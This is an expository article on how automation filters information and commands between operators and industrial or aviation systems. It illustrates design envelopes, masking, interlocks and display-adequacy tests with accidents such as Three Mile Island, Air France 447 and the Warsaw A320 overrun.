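# Automation between operator and system: what it filters, and why it adapts poorly outside its design envelope

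## The operator, the automation and the designer

Automation is machinery, today mostly software, that senses the state of a system and acts on it without waiting for a person. In an airliner, a nuclear power plant or a driverless taxi, it stands between the system and the people in charge. When the pilot of a modern airliner moves the stick, a computer works out how far the surfaces on the wings and tail should turn. When someone in a control room reads a pressure off a screen, software has already picked that reading out of thousands. So automation runs the system from moment to moment and also filters what passes between the system and the people, by selecting, combining, translating, limiting or suppressing it.

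Designers decide in advance what the automation will filter, based on the conditions they expect. When conditions turn out differently, the automation keeps filtering in the same way, and operators have to understand and handle the situation through that filter. Research on this problem goes back to the 1960s, when engineers at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark set out to study the reliability of nuclear plant equipment and found that they had to study the operators too.

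### Supervisory control

In this field, an operator is whoever is responsible for a running system, such as a pilot, a control-room crew, or a person supervising driverless cars remotely. Operating an automated system is called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, traces the name to an analogy with a human boss. The boss gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

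Supervisory control has a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, the operator sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information from a computer that itself closes a control loop, meaning that it measures the result of its own action and corrects the next one, as a thermostat does. In the broad sense, the computer need only condense data for display or expand a short command into many detailed actions, even if it never checks the result. The difference matters a good deal to an engineer. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the operator may be unable to see it, because in both cases he or she sees and acts only through the computer.

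They break the operator's work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it while making small adjustments, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. Monitoring and adjusting alternate at short intervals. Interventions lead to new instructions more slowly, and learning informs planning over long periods. Their simplest example is an elevator operator who notices a late passenger and presses the button that reopens the closing doors. Little can go wrong because the operator can see both the doors and the passenger. A power plant's crew cannot see the process directly. The crew also does little or no manual control, so it cannot rely on a feel for the process and depends on what the displays and controls provide.

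### Two channels

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, drew the operator at the top, the physical process at the bottom and a computer between them. Information travels up and commands travel down, both through the computer. *X* is the true state of the process, the actual temperatures, pressures and flows, to which nobody has direct access. Sensors deliver a set of measurements, *Y*, which the computer turns into what the operator sees. The computer also turns the operator's commands into *U*, the signals that drive valves and motors.

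The computer can also go from *Y* to *U* by itself, as an autopilot does when it holds altitude. The operator's only part in this inner loop is to set its target or interrupt it. In large systems, one computer exchanges information with the operator and many smaller ones run the equipment. The link between the first computer and the others may be slow or have limited bandwidth.

An operator can therefore be wrong about the system either because no sensor measures the quantity that matters or because the display omits the measurement. A command can also fail, either because the interface has no way to express what the operator wants or because the computer accepts the command but limits it.

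The channels also depend on each other. Andersson's doctoral thesis on process control, *Representing human-automation challenges* (2014), describes the crew of a heat and power plant who are trying to burn fuel efficiently. They adjust the flow of air, fuel and water, and the screens show them how the combustion responds. Because the quality of the fuel varies in ways they do not know beforehand, each adjustment also teaches them something about the fire. Automation that takes over or restricts the adjusting therefore also removes some of the crew's means of finding out how the plant behaves, even if the displays stay the same.

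### Three parties to a decision

Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, describe supervisory control as the joint work of the designers, the automatic control system and the operating staff. "The designer" here usually means many people in several firms. Long before an accident, they decided what the displays show, which commands the computer accepts, which quantities to measure and under what conditions a pump must stop. They are not in the control room when a pipe breaks, but these decisions are still in force because the designers built them into the machine and the operators' training. The designers still influence a crew that has switched the automation off, because the crew reads the plant the way its instructors and manuals taught.

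The control systems of 1987 largely carried out what their designers had decided, so one could count only two parties, the operator and the designer. Andersson similarly describes the regulator as holding a model of the process and the designer's intention for controlling it. Counting the automation separately is still useful because it applies the designers' earlier decisions to measurements they never saw, often before any operator has looked at them.

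Breaking a decision into steps makes the division of work clearer. A person or a machine has to observe the plant, identify its state, judge what that state means for safety and production, choose a target state, plan how to reach it, and act. Where events move too fast for people, or the consequences are too serious, designers take over the whole sequence by building an automatic shutdown. Operators then have the separate job of keeping the plant running without reaching the limits that trigger it, so in principle they and the designers have nothing to discuss.

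Rasmussen and Goodstein argue that, in practice, designers rarely trust the protection completely, so they tell operators to watch it and intervene if it fails. Operators can only do that well if they know why the protection was designed as it was. Rasmussen and Goodstein count mistaken overruling of automatic safety actions among the major prediction problems in safety assessment.

At other times, the designer and the operator each make part of a decision. Designers pick several typical events, for instance a small and a large loss-of-coolant accident (a leak from the circuit that carries heat away from the reactor core). They work out the countermeasures and issue them as written instructions, but leave the operators to diagnose which event they are facing. Real events vary more than these categories do, and the equipment available on a given day depends on what is under repair, so following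 the instructions exactly will sometimes be wrong. Rasmussen and Goodstein conclude that the operator is better understood as the designer's representative on site, who finishes the design for the particular case.

The designer is part of the team but is usually out of reach. Engineering manuals explain how equipment works but seldom why someone chose it. Rasmussen and Goodstein report that plant owners have trouble getting suppliers to explain the reasons for a design, and that someone typically has to search the minutes of old project meetings because the person who knew has changed jobs.

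### The design envelope

The design envelope is the set of system states and surrounding conditions that the designers anticipated and provided for. The designers choose its edges. DOE's *Design Basis*, a glossary entry of the US Department of Energy, refers to values "chosen for controlling parameters as reference bounds of design". These edges are different from the system's physical limits, which are the points at which a vessel bursts or a wing breaks.

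Usually the envelope lies well inside the physical limits. American and European rules for large airliners, for example, require a structure that can carry one and a half times the highest load the designers expect in service. A pilot who exceeds that expected load has left the envelope, but the wing will probably hold. A system can also leave its envelope without coming near any physical limit. A driverless car whose software has no provision for hand signals does so when it meets a police officer directing traffic by hand, even if the car and the road are in perfect order.

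The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary has terms for events inside and outside a nuclear plant's design envelope. *Design-basis accident* defines such an accident as a postulated one that a plant must withstand without losing what it needs to protect public health and safety. *Design-basis phenomena* extends the idea to natural events and lists earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes and floods. Both kinds are commonly called "design basis events". *Beyond design-basis accidents* covers accident sequences that are possible but were not fully considered in the design because someone judged them too unlikely. Regulators still analyse these sequences to learn what a design can withstand. An event outside the envelope may therefore be one that someone imagined but left out of the design after estimating its probability.

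Regulators can also move the edge of the design envelope. According to a 2016 technical document from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), one of the main changes between the 2000 and 2012 versions of its design standard was to bring "design extension conditions", accidents more severe than the design basis ones, into what it calls the plant design envelope. The IAEA had finished drafting the 2012 version before March 2011, when a tsunami overtopped the sea wall at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. A later revision strengthened the requirements for natural hazards worse than a site's study had predicted. The IAEA also concedes that existing plants may not be able to meet all of the new requirements, so two reactors running today can have quite different envelopes.

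In aviation, the design envelope consists of certified conditions. A manufacturer must show the authorities that an aircraft behaves acceptably over a range of speeds, altitudes, weights and loads, and after certain failures, such as the loss of an engine during take-off. The flight manual then lists the limits the crew must respect. Pilots call the permitted combinations of speed, altitude and load the "flight envelope". This is only part of the design envelope, which also includes the failures and weather that the designers provided for.

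Makers of automated vehicles specify an operational design domain, the conditions under which a vehicle is meant to drive itself. A taxi service might limit its cars to certain streets in one city, below a certain speed and never in snow. This differs in kind from a nuclear design basis, because a vehicle company can keep its cars off the road when it snows, but a reactor's designers cannot prevent earthquakes by leaving them out of the design basis. The vehicle, or someone watching over it, must still notice when conditions change in the middle of a trip.

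### Three classes of event

Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, sort events by how new they are, first to the operators and then to the designers.

Familiar events come up often, and operators have the skill to deal with them. For example, when the fuel in a boiler is damper than yesterday's, the crew changes the air flow.

Unfamiliar but anticipated events are rare, so operators have little experience of them, though designers have prepared for them. One example is a large loss-of-coolant accident. Few operators will ever face one outside a simulator, but the plant has automatic shutdown, emergency cooling and a procedure for operators to follow.

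Unanticipated events are also rare, and because the designers have prepared nothing for them, the operators must devise a response themselves. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. No procedure existed for losing all three. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the runway at Sioux City, where the aircraft crashed on landing. More than half of the people on board survived.

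The classes lie on a continuum, and an event can move from one to another. Once investigators have explained an accident and engineers have written a procedure for the next one, that event counts as anticipated. But there will always be unanticipated events in the last class. Vicente and Rasmussen base this point on the work of the task force that drew lessons from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the partial meltdown of an American reactor. The task force had pointed out that the events in a design basis are representative scenarios, which designers select for their likelihood and severity, and that they do not cover everything that can happen. If engineers design a display by listing events and asking what information each one calls for, the display therefore cannot cater for an event that is missing from the list.

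Vicente and Rasmussen go further and call unanticipated events the major cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. They rely partly on early reviews at Risø of 29 nuclear cases with serious consequences and 100 air transport accidents. The reviewers found that the errors behind the accidents arose when operators faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. The reviews covered only accidents, and if a plant's designers handled the anticipated events well, the accidents that still occur will mostly involve unanticipated ones. It is also hard to judge after the fact what someone could have foreseen. The weaker claim that unanticipated events happen and are sometimes grave does not depend on these counts.

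There is no agreement on how to deal with events the designers did not foresee. One approach is to design for more states, so that fewer events are unforeseen. Rasmussen and Goodstein saw this happening after Three Mile Island, when the industry began to favour procedures that start from symptoms instead of named events, which meant that designers planned the diagnosis in advance as well. They wanted instead to equip operators to improvise, by giving them the designers' models and analytical tools. A third approach, made prominent by the makers of automated vehicles, is to state the design envelope and refuse to operate outside it. This works best where the system can stop safely, as a car on a quiet street usually can. It works less well for an airliner at cruising altitude, which has no safe way to stop, or for a reactor, whose core keeps producing heat long after the operators shut it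 down.

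## How automation changes what operators see and what they can send

A reading on a control-room screen has already passed through several rules set by the system's designers. These rules determine what to measure, when to accept a sensor's output, how to combine it with other readings and what should trigger an alarm. Each rule discards some information, and the crew usually cannot see what was discarded.

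*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) offers a precise way to describe the information operators lose. It treats a situation as the combined states of the machine, the operator and the surroundings. The operator's state contains all the information the operator has at that moment, so the operator can tell two situations apart only if this information differs between them. The paper's example is a car's warning light for low brake fluid. While the light is off, the driver cannot tell a sound system from one that is leaking but has not yet reached the critical level. If the light may be broken, the driver also cannot rule out that the fluid is already at the critical level.

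A display sorts the system's states into groups and shows the operator only which group the current state is in. This does no harm as long as the right action is the same for every state in the group.

### Measuring a stand-in

Designers often measure a substitute for the quantity operators care about, because the substitute is easier to measure and usually changes with that quantity. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, involved two such substitutes.

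In the reactor at Three Mile Island, water under high pressure carried heat away from the core. A tank called the pressurizer, partly filled with steam, kept the pressure steady, and a relief valve at the top opened if the pressure rose too far. During the accident, the valve opened as it should but then failed to close, so cooling water kept escaping. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only whether the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and the leak went on for more than two hours.

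In terms of Sheridan's diagram, the light displayed *U*, a command, where the operators expected *Y*, a measurement. The plant's owner had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. Operators needed the light only when the valve stuck, but it showed the valve's position reliably only when the valve obeyed its commands.

The other stand-in was the water level in the pressurizer. The operators had no gauge for the water around the core, but a partly full pressurizer normally means that everything below it is full. With an opening at the top of the pressurizer, however, steam formed elsewhere in the circuit and pushed water up into the tank, so its level rose while the system was losing water. The emergency injection pumps started automatically and delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they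 cut the flow to less than 100. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

Neither instrument had broken, but the Commission blamed the displays only in part. The operators did not heed other signs of the leak. Their training had not prepared them, and the written procedure for a stuck relief valve omitted the fact that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve, a second valve that can shut off the same path.

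Some people in the industry had also anticipated the event quite accurately. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, which had a reactor from the same maker, Babcock & Wilcox. There too the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the injection. Nothing serious followed, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power and the block valve was shut after about 20 minutes. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox and the Tennessee Valley Authority and an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission pointed out the danger before the accident. Nobody passed the warning on to the utilities, and the control room and its procedures did not allow for such an event.

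### Suppressing alarms

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the crew could not silence the unimportant ones. Burns and Roe, the firm that engineered the plant, had recognized this danger during design but never resolved it. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Several instruments went off scale because nobody had designed them to follow the course of an accident. An instrument's range also filters information, because every value beyond the end of the scale looks the same.

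Designers can reduce a flood of alarms by having the computer suppress those that merely follow from another. For instance, steam flow to a turbine drops when the turbine stops, so a designer can write a rule that blocks the low-flow alarm whenever the turbine has stopped. The rule works well if the stopped turbine is the only reason for the low flow, but if a steam pipe has also broken, it blocks an alarm that would have pointed to the break. Hiding 95 of a hundred alarms may help a crew find the important one, but only if the designers judged correctly which 95 to hide.

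### Checking and combining readings

Computers also compare sensors with each other and discard readings that look wrong. These checks can work as designed and still leave a crew badly informed, as happened on Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The details come from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority.

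An airliner's computer calculates airspeed by comparing the pressure of the oncoming air, measured by a forward-facing tube called a Pitot probe, with the pressure of the still air around the aircraft. Other calculations then use the result. In the BEA's example, ice blocks a probe on an A330 cruising at 35,000 feet. The indicated airspeed falls from 272 knots to 97, the indicated altitude drops by about 300 feet, the calculated outside temperature rises from −54 °C to −31 °C, and a 30-knot headwind becomes a 249-knot tailwind. These figures all depend on the same blocked tube, so a pilot who checks them against one another gets no independent evidence.

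The A330 has three airspeed systems, and its flight control computers normally use the median of the three values. If one value strays too far from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two disagree too much, the computers discard both and switch to simpler rules for responding to the pilot's stick. The software behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes relied on one angle sensor at a time and had nothing to compare it with.

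This kind of voting works for faults that affect one sensor at a time, but two probes that ice up together can outvote a good one. Airbus's designers anticipated this and added another check, which triggers the same switch if the voted airspeed falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

Shortly after 2:10 a.m., ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The checks caught the problem almost immediately. The autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the computers changed their control rules. The crew's screen listed only these consequences. No message stated that the computers had rejected the airspeeds, although this had caused all the other changes and the crew needed to know it to choose the right procedure. The BEA notes that several systems had identified the source of the problem, but each generated messages only about the effects on itself. It recommended that the European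 regulator study a dedicated warning.

The two copilots in the cockpit noticed that they had lost their speed indications but never connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled.

### A warning that stopped during the stall

A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The A330 measures this angle with sensors that need a reasonable airflow to work, so its designers made the computer treat the angle readings as invalid when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. The stall warning then cannot sound. The BEA explains that this prevents false warnings. An airliner moving that slowly is ordinarily on the ground.

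Air France 447 was falling with an angle of attack of about 40 degrees, and at times its measured speeds dropped below 60 knots. At those speeds the system treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped although the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the angle of attack decreased, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. On at least two occasions he seems to have responded by pulling the nose up, which was the wrong action but silenced the warning. The cockpit did not display the angle of attack, so the pilots could not check the warning against it. They did have other signs of a stall: buffet, which is the vibration a stall causes, and instruments that showed a high nose and a rapid loss of altitude.

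AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a summary of the investigation, says that the stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds and that the pilots never referred to it. Other crews in similar incidents had tended to dismiss the warning as false. Once the A330 has lost its normal protections, turbulence at cruising altitude can trigger brief warnings that are usually harmless. The BEA also thinks the aircraft was probably beyond recovery by the time the warning became intermittent, so it would be wrong to conclude that the warning's silence caused the accident. The intermittent warning mattered most for the captain, who returned from his rest break about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected and had to work out what was happening from the instruments and cockpit sounds.

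A validity check can also make a display seem more reliable than it is. The A330's flight director shows green crossbars that indicate which way to steer. On this flight they disappeared when too few speed readings were valid and reappeared automatically when the readings agreed again. The autopilot, in contrast, came back on only if someone pressed a button. The BEA suggests that disappearing and reappearing made the bars more credible, since their presence implied that their guidance was valid. At times they indicated a nose-up attitude while the stall warning was sounding, and the pilot may have followed them.

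### Masking

Automation that controls the process, as well as reporting on it, can hide a fault by correcting its effects. When this happens, which is called masking, the displayed variables stay normal while the safety margin shrinks.

In a hypothetical example, a tank with a capacity of 2,000 litres holds 1,000. Customers draw 10 litres a second. A controller adjusts an inflow valve to keep the level constant, and the valve can supply at most 14 litres a second. The operator sees the level and will hear an alarm if it falls to 800 litres. The tank then starts to leak, and the leak grows by 0.1 litres a second every minute.

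With ideal control, the inflow rises exactly as fast as the leak. After *t* minutes the leak is 0.1*t* litres a second and the inflow is 10 + 0.1*t*. The level does not move until the valve is fully open, which happens when 0.1*t* = 4, at 40 minutes. At *s* minutes after that, the tank is losing 0.1*s* litres a second, or 6*s* litres a minute, and has lost 3*s*² litres in total. The alarm sounds when 3*s*² = 200, a little over 8 minutes after the valve is fully open. The tank is empty when 3*s*² = 1,000, about 18 minutes after the valve is fully open.

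| Minutes since the leak began | Leak (L/s) | Inflow (L/s) | Contents (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 2 | 12 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 4 | 14 | 1,000 |
| 48 | 4.8 | 14 | 800 (alarm) |
| 58 | 5.8 | 14 | 0 |

By minute 40 the leak has drained 4,800 litres, nearly five times what is in the tank, and the level display has shown nothing unusual. Someone standing beside the tank would have noticed the wet floor much earlier.

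Without a controller, the inflow would stay at 10. By the same arithmetic, the alarm would sound at about minute 8 and, if nobody acted, the tank would be empty about 10 minutes later. The operator gets the same 10 minutes' warning in both cases. At minute 8, however, the leak is only 0.8 litres a second, and opening the valve would more than make up for it. With the controller, the leak has reached 4.8 litres a second by the alarm at minute 48 and the valve is already wide open, so the operator has to find the leak or cut off the customers.

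The controller kept the tank supplied for 40 minutes longer, but it also hid the early sign of trouble. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this effect in 1983 when she remarked that automatic control can camouflage a failure. The information was still available in the position of the valve. An alarm that compared inflow with outflow and sounded at a difference of one litre a second would go off at minute 10, about 48 minutes before the tank ran dry. But a designer has to think of that comparison, and in a real plant, where demand varies, the alarm would also sometimes sound when nothing was wrong.

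### China Airlines 006

Something similar happened on 19 February 1985 to China Airlines 006, a Boeing 747 cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet from Taipei to Los Angeles. The outermost engine on the right wing lost power. With two engines working on the left and only one on the right, the uneven thrust pushes the nose to the right, and the right wing tends to drop. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but this autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers, the movable panels on the wings, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

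The autopilot used those panels to keep the aircraft close to its course while the crew tried to restart the engine. The airspeed fell from 254 knots to below 240, which made the panels less effective. The captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled further to the right, nosed over and fell out of control. The captain did not stabilize it until 9,500 feet. It landed at San Francisco with major structural damage. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

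Here the failed engine corresponds to the leak, the bank angle to the water level, and the wing panels to the inflow valve. When the captain took over, the aircraft already needed a large correction, and it began to roll as soon as the autopilot stopped supplying one. The match is not exact, because this crew knew that an engine had failed and could see the speed dropping, and the first officer noticed a slight bank to the right at about the time the captain disconnected the autopilot. But the small bank angle gave little indication of how large a correction the autopilot was making to keep it small.

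The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Masking is compatible with that finding and helps to explain why the trouble was easy to miss. As the aircraft rolled, the horizon line turned vertical on the captain's, the first officer's and the standby instruments. The first officer took this for a malfunction, although all three instruments agreed and none showed a failure flag. The flight had looked so normal a minute before that an instrument fault must have seemed more likely than such an extreme attitude.

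### Translating and limiting commands

Automation can filter the commands an operator sends. The computer may translate a command into detailed actions, pass on only part of it, hold it until certain conditions apply, or refuse it.

The A330's computers translate the pilot's side-stick movements. In their normal mode, moving the stick forward or back commands a load factor, roughly how heavy the occupants feel, and the computers move the tail surfaces to produce it. Moving the stick sideways commands a rate of roll. If the computers detect unreliable data, as happened on Air France 447, forward and backward movements still command a load factor, but sideways movements control the wing panels directly. The BEA thinks that difficulty adjusting to this change in roll control, while pitch control stayed the same, may be one reason the pilot made such strong nose-up inputs while he was busy controlling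 the roll.

Translating commands can also remove information. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot who holds altitude while losing speed has to pull the stick further and further back, and can feel the stall coming. The A330 in this degraded mode needs no such pull, so if thrust is too low, it can slow down and stall with nobody touching the stick. Certification authorities had accepted this because the computers prevent a stall in normal mode. The BEA considers that the missing cue could have contributed to the pilot's failure to recognize the stall. Andersson's power-plant crew would similarly lose its feel for the fire if automation took over the adjusting.

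Automation may carry out only part of an operator's command. In an A330's normal mode, the computers keep the angle of attack below the stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Engineers call this kind of limit envelope protection. The crew lost this protection when the computers rejected the airspeed readings. Their screen showed that protections had been lost but not which ones, and the limit on load factor remained. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have fully understood the change and may have still believed the aircraft could not stall.

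### Holding commands back: Warsaw

An interlock blocks a command until certain conditions hold. After touchdown, an airliner slows down with wheel brakes, reverse thrust, and spoilers, which rise from the wings and press the aircraft onto its wheels. Some of these devices are extremely dangerous in the air. In 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand, killing all 223 people on board, after a thrust reverser deployed during the climb. The designers of the Airbus A320 had the computer block such devices until it had evidence that the aircraft had landed, including compression of the main landing gear legs under the aircraft's weight.

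On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 came in to land at Warsaw in a thunderstorm. The official account is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). According to the *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the control tower had warned of wind shear, a sudden change of wind, and the pilot flying used a higher approach speed, as the flight manual instructed. The aircraft touched down very lightly. Its left landing gear leg did not compress enough for the computer to register a landing, so the spoilers and thrust reversers deployed about nine seconds late. *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, a synopsis of the case, adds that the wheel brakes became effective only 13 seconds after touchdown. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and over an earth bank, and two people died.

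At 150 knots, a typical landing speed for an aircraft of this size, the plane covers about 700 metres of runway in nine seconds. The pilots were trying to brake during this time, but the computer did not carry out their commands.

At Warsaw, the computer relied on a compressed landing-gear leg, a sign of weight on the wheels, as evidence that the aircraft was on the ground. Operators at Three Mile Island had similarly relied on a light showing a command signal as evidence that a valve had closed. The Warsaw pilots had better evidence but could not pass it on to the computer. The computer's rule and the manual's rule of approaching faster in wind shear were each sensible for their own purpose, but the faster approach probably made the problem worse, because a wing moving faster carries more of the aircraft's weight and leaves less on the wheels.

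No setting of this interlock is safe in every case. If the designers require less evidence of a landing, the brakes work sooner after a light touchdown, but a faulty sensor is more likely to release the spoilers or reversers in the air.

### Accepting a command and ignoring it

A computer can also accept and display a command without carrying it out. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, describe an incident that a crew reported to NASA. The autopilot was taking their airliner up to 27,000 feet. As they were leaving 26,500, air traffic control told them to descend to 24,000, and the first officer dialled in the new altitude. The aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude and they found they were at 28,500.

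The autopilot had already begun to level off at 27,000 feet, a phase called capture. Dialling in a new altitude during capture cancelled the levelling-off. Because the new altitude was below the climbing aircraft, the autopilot continued the climb with no target. The dial showed the 24,000 feet the pilots had entered, and nothing on the display indicated that the autopilot would not act on it.

### A formal test of what a display may hide

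Every display has to leave something out, so designers need a way to decide which omissions are safe. Degani and colleagues set out a mathematical test. It needs four things:

- a model of the machine, which lists its states and where each event (a button press, say, or an automatic change) takes it from each state
- a model of the machine as the user understands it, usually simpler, which they take from manuals and training
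- the display, which may show an event, hide it, or make several different events look the same
- the task, which states what the user must be able to predict or avoid

The test runs both models together through every possible sequence of events and records which machine states correspond to which states in the user's model. The user's model fails if the machine can make a visible move with no counterpart in that model. It also fails if the same event, in what looks to the user like the same situation, can lead to outcomes that differ in a way that matters for the task. Otherwise, the display and the user's model are adequate for that task, even if they leave out much of the machine's behavior.

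One of their examples is a machine with four states and three buttons, here called A, B and C. State 4 is dangerous, and the task is never to enter it. This table follows from their description:

| Current state | Press A | Press B | Press C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | danger | safe | safe |
| 2 | safe | danger | safe |
| 3 | safe | danger | safe |

Suppose the display has one lamp, which is green in states 1, 2 and 3 and red in state 4. The lamp is always correct, but the display fails the test because pressing A is safe in state 2 and leads to danger in state 1, and the lamp is green in both. If the green lamp is replaced with two, one for state 1 and one for "state 2 or 3", the display passes. The user still can't tell state 2 from state 3, but doesn't need to, because the same buttons are safe in both. Degani and colleagues design displays this way, starting with the coarsest grouping of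 states and splitting a group only where an ambiguity remains, which produces the simplest adequate display.

They then applied the test to the autopilot from the incident, after studying its behaviour in a flight simulator. The pilot had to be able to tell at any time whether the aircraft would eventually level off at the selected altitude. The display failed the test because, during capture, the outcome of dialling in a new altitude depends on the altitude at which capture began, which no instrument shows or stores.

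Suppose an aircraft climbing to 27,000 feet began its capture at 26,400 and is now passing 26,700. If the pilot dials in 26,500, the autopilot will go back and level off there, but if the pilot dials in 26,300, it will keep climbing without limit. The display looks the same before either change. The training manual implied that any new setting the aircraft had already passed would cancel the levelling-off, which is wrong for 26,500.

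The reported incident is weaker evidence for this flaw than it may seem, because the manual's rule gave the right answer. The crew's new altitude, 24,000 feet, was well below both the current altitude and any plausible start of the capture, so a pilot who remembered the rule would have expected the climb to continue. The incident does show that the change was hard to notice. A display can pass the formal test and still have that problem, since the test is based on the assumption that users perceive what the display shows and draw the right conclusions. Moses and Shamo make a similar assumption about the quality of the display. The crew at Three Mile Island could not have met that assumption with over 100 alarms sounding.

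### Why the guarantee depends on the model

Degani and colleagues state that they take the machine's behaviour as given and assume it is deterministic, meaning that the same event in the same internal state always has the same result. A display that passes the test is therefore adequate for the modelled machine, but whether it is adequate for the real machine in the plant depends on how closely the model matches it.

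Operators at Three Mile Island needed to know whether coolant was escaping through the relief valve. Suppose an engineer models the valve as either open or closed and assumes that a command to close always closes it. A light that shows the command is then enough, because the command determines the valve's position. It is no longer enough if the model includes a third state, in which the valve has received the command to close but is still open. The light looks the same whether the valve is closed or stuck, but operators can leave the valve alone if it is closed and must shut the block valve if it is stuck. The reasoning is valid in both cases, and the conclusion changes only because the second model includes the stuck state.

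The same analysis applies to the A330's stall warning. If the model allows measured speeds below 60 knots only on the ground, silence reliably means that the aircraft is not stalled in flight. If the model also includes stalls deep enough to bring the measured speeds below 60 knots, silence can mean either that the aircraft is not stalled or that it is too deeply stalled for the warning to sound.

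Engineers can and should include failures in the model, and the test will then expose displays that hide them. But twenty components that can each be working or failed already give more than a million combinations, and a power plant has thousands of components. So someone has to choose which failures to include, much as regulators choose the events in a design basis, and a failure that nobody thought of will be missing from both the model and the design basis.

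## Why automation is hard to change outside its design envelope

Designers base a machine's rules on assumptions about what will happen, but they mostly build in only the rules. The A330's software contains the 60-knot rule that silenced the stall warning on Air France 447, but not the reason for the rule. The computer therefore cannot check whether that reason still holds, and it applies the rule even when the aircraft is falling.

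Most of these rules take one of five forms:

| Form | Example | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The tank alarm sounds at 800 litres | A falling level is an early sign of a leak |
| Mode | During capture, a new altitude cancels the levelling-off | Pilots can tell that capture has begun |
| Validity rule | The A330 ignores angle readings below 60 knots | An aircraft that slow is on the ground |
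| Interlock | The A320 holds back its spoilers and reversers until the landing gear compresses | An aircraft that has landed rests heavily on its wheels |
| Fail-safe direction | An electric office lock opens when the power fails | Trapped people are a greater danger than burglars |

A fail-safe direction is the position a device takes when it loses power or its signal. A lock's designer chooses this position to guard against one danger, which can leave the lock unsafe against another. The lock on a bank vault, for example, stays shut in a power cut because its designer worried more about thieves than about fire.

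Designers can add a check on an assumption. For example, they could keep the A330's stall warning active below 60 knots whenever the landing gear is up. That would cover the situation on Air France 447, but the rule depends on a working landing gear sensor.

### Requisite variety

In the 1950s the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described a limit that applies to any controller, human or machine. He called it the law of requisite variety, "variety" being the number of distinct possibilities. Suppose a tank starts each day with a surplus of 0 to 7 whole litres, which makes eight possible disturbances. The controller can drain 0, 1, 2 or 3 litres, which makes four responses. The best it can do to keep the results uniform is this:

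| Surplus (L) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drained (L) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Left over (L) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No other choice of four responses can reduce the number of outcomes below two. Draining a fixed amount leaves a different remainder for each surplus, so each response can produce a given remainder at most once. The four responses can therefore produce the same remainder for at most four of the eight surpluses, which means there are at least 8 ÷ 4 = 2 outcomes. The controller needs eight responses to leave no remainder every time.

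The bound holds only if different disturbances, met with the same response, lead to different outcomes. Engineers look for responses that break this condition. If the controller could empty the tank and refill it to the right level, that one response would deal with all eight cases. A reactor's automatic shutdown comes close because it stops the chain reaction whatever triggered the shutdown, but the core still produces heat, and how to remove that heat depends on which equipment still works. The law also applies only to the number of outcomes, not to how good they are, so if four litres too many does no harm, two outcomes are acceptable.

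Vicente and Rasmussen conclude from the law that simplifying a plant's controls cannot remove the plant's complexity. The designer, the machine or the operator still has to deal with it. Designers set all of conventional automation's responses before it enters service. When an event outside the design envelope requires a different one, the operators have to supply it, and each command that an interlock blocks reduces their options.

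### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must match the structure of the system it controls, part for part.

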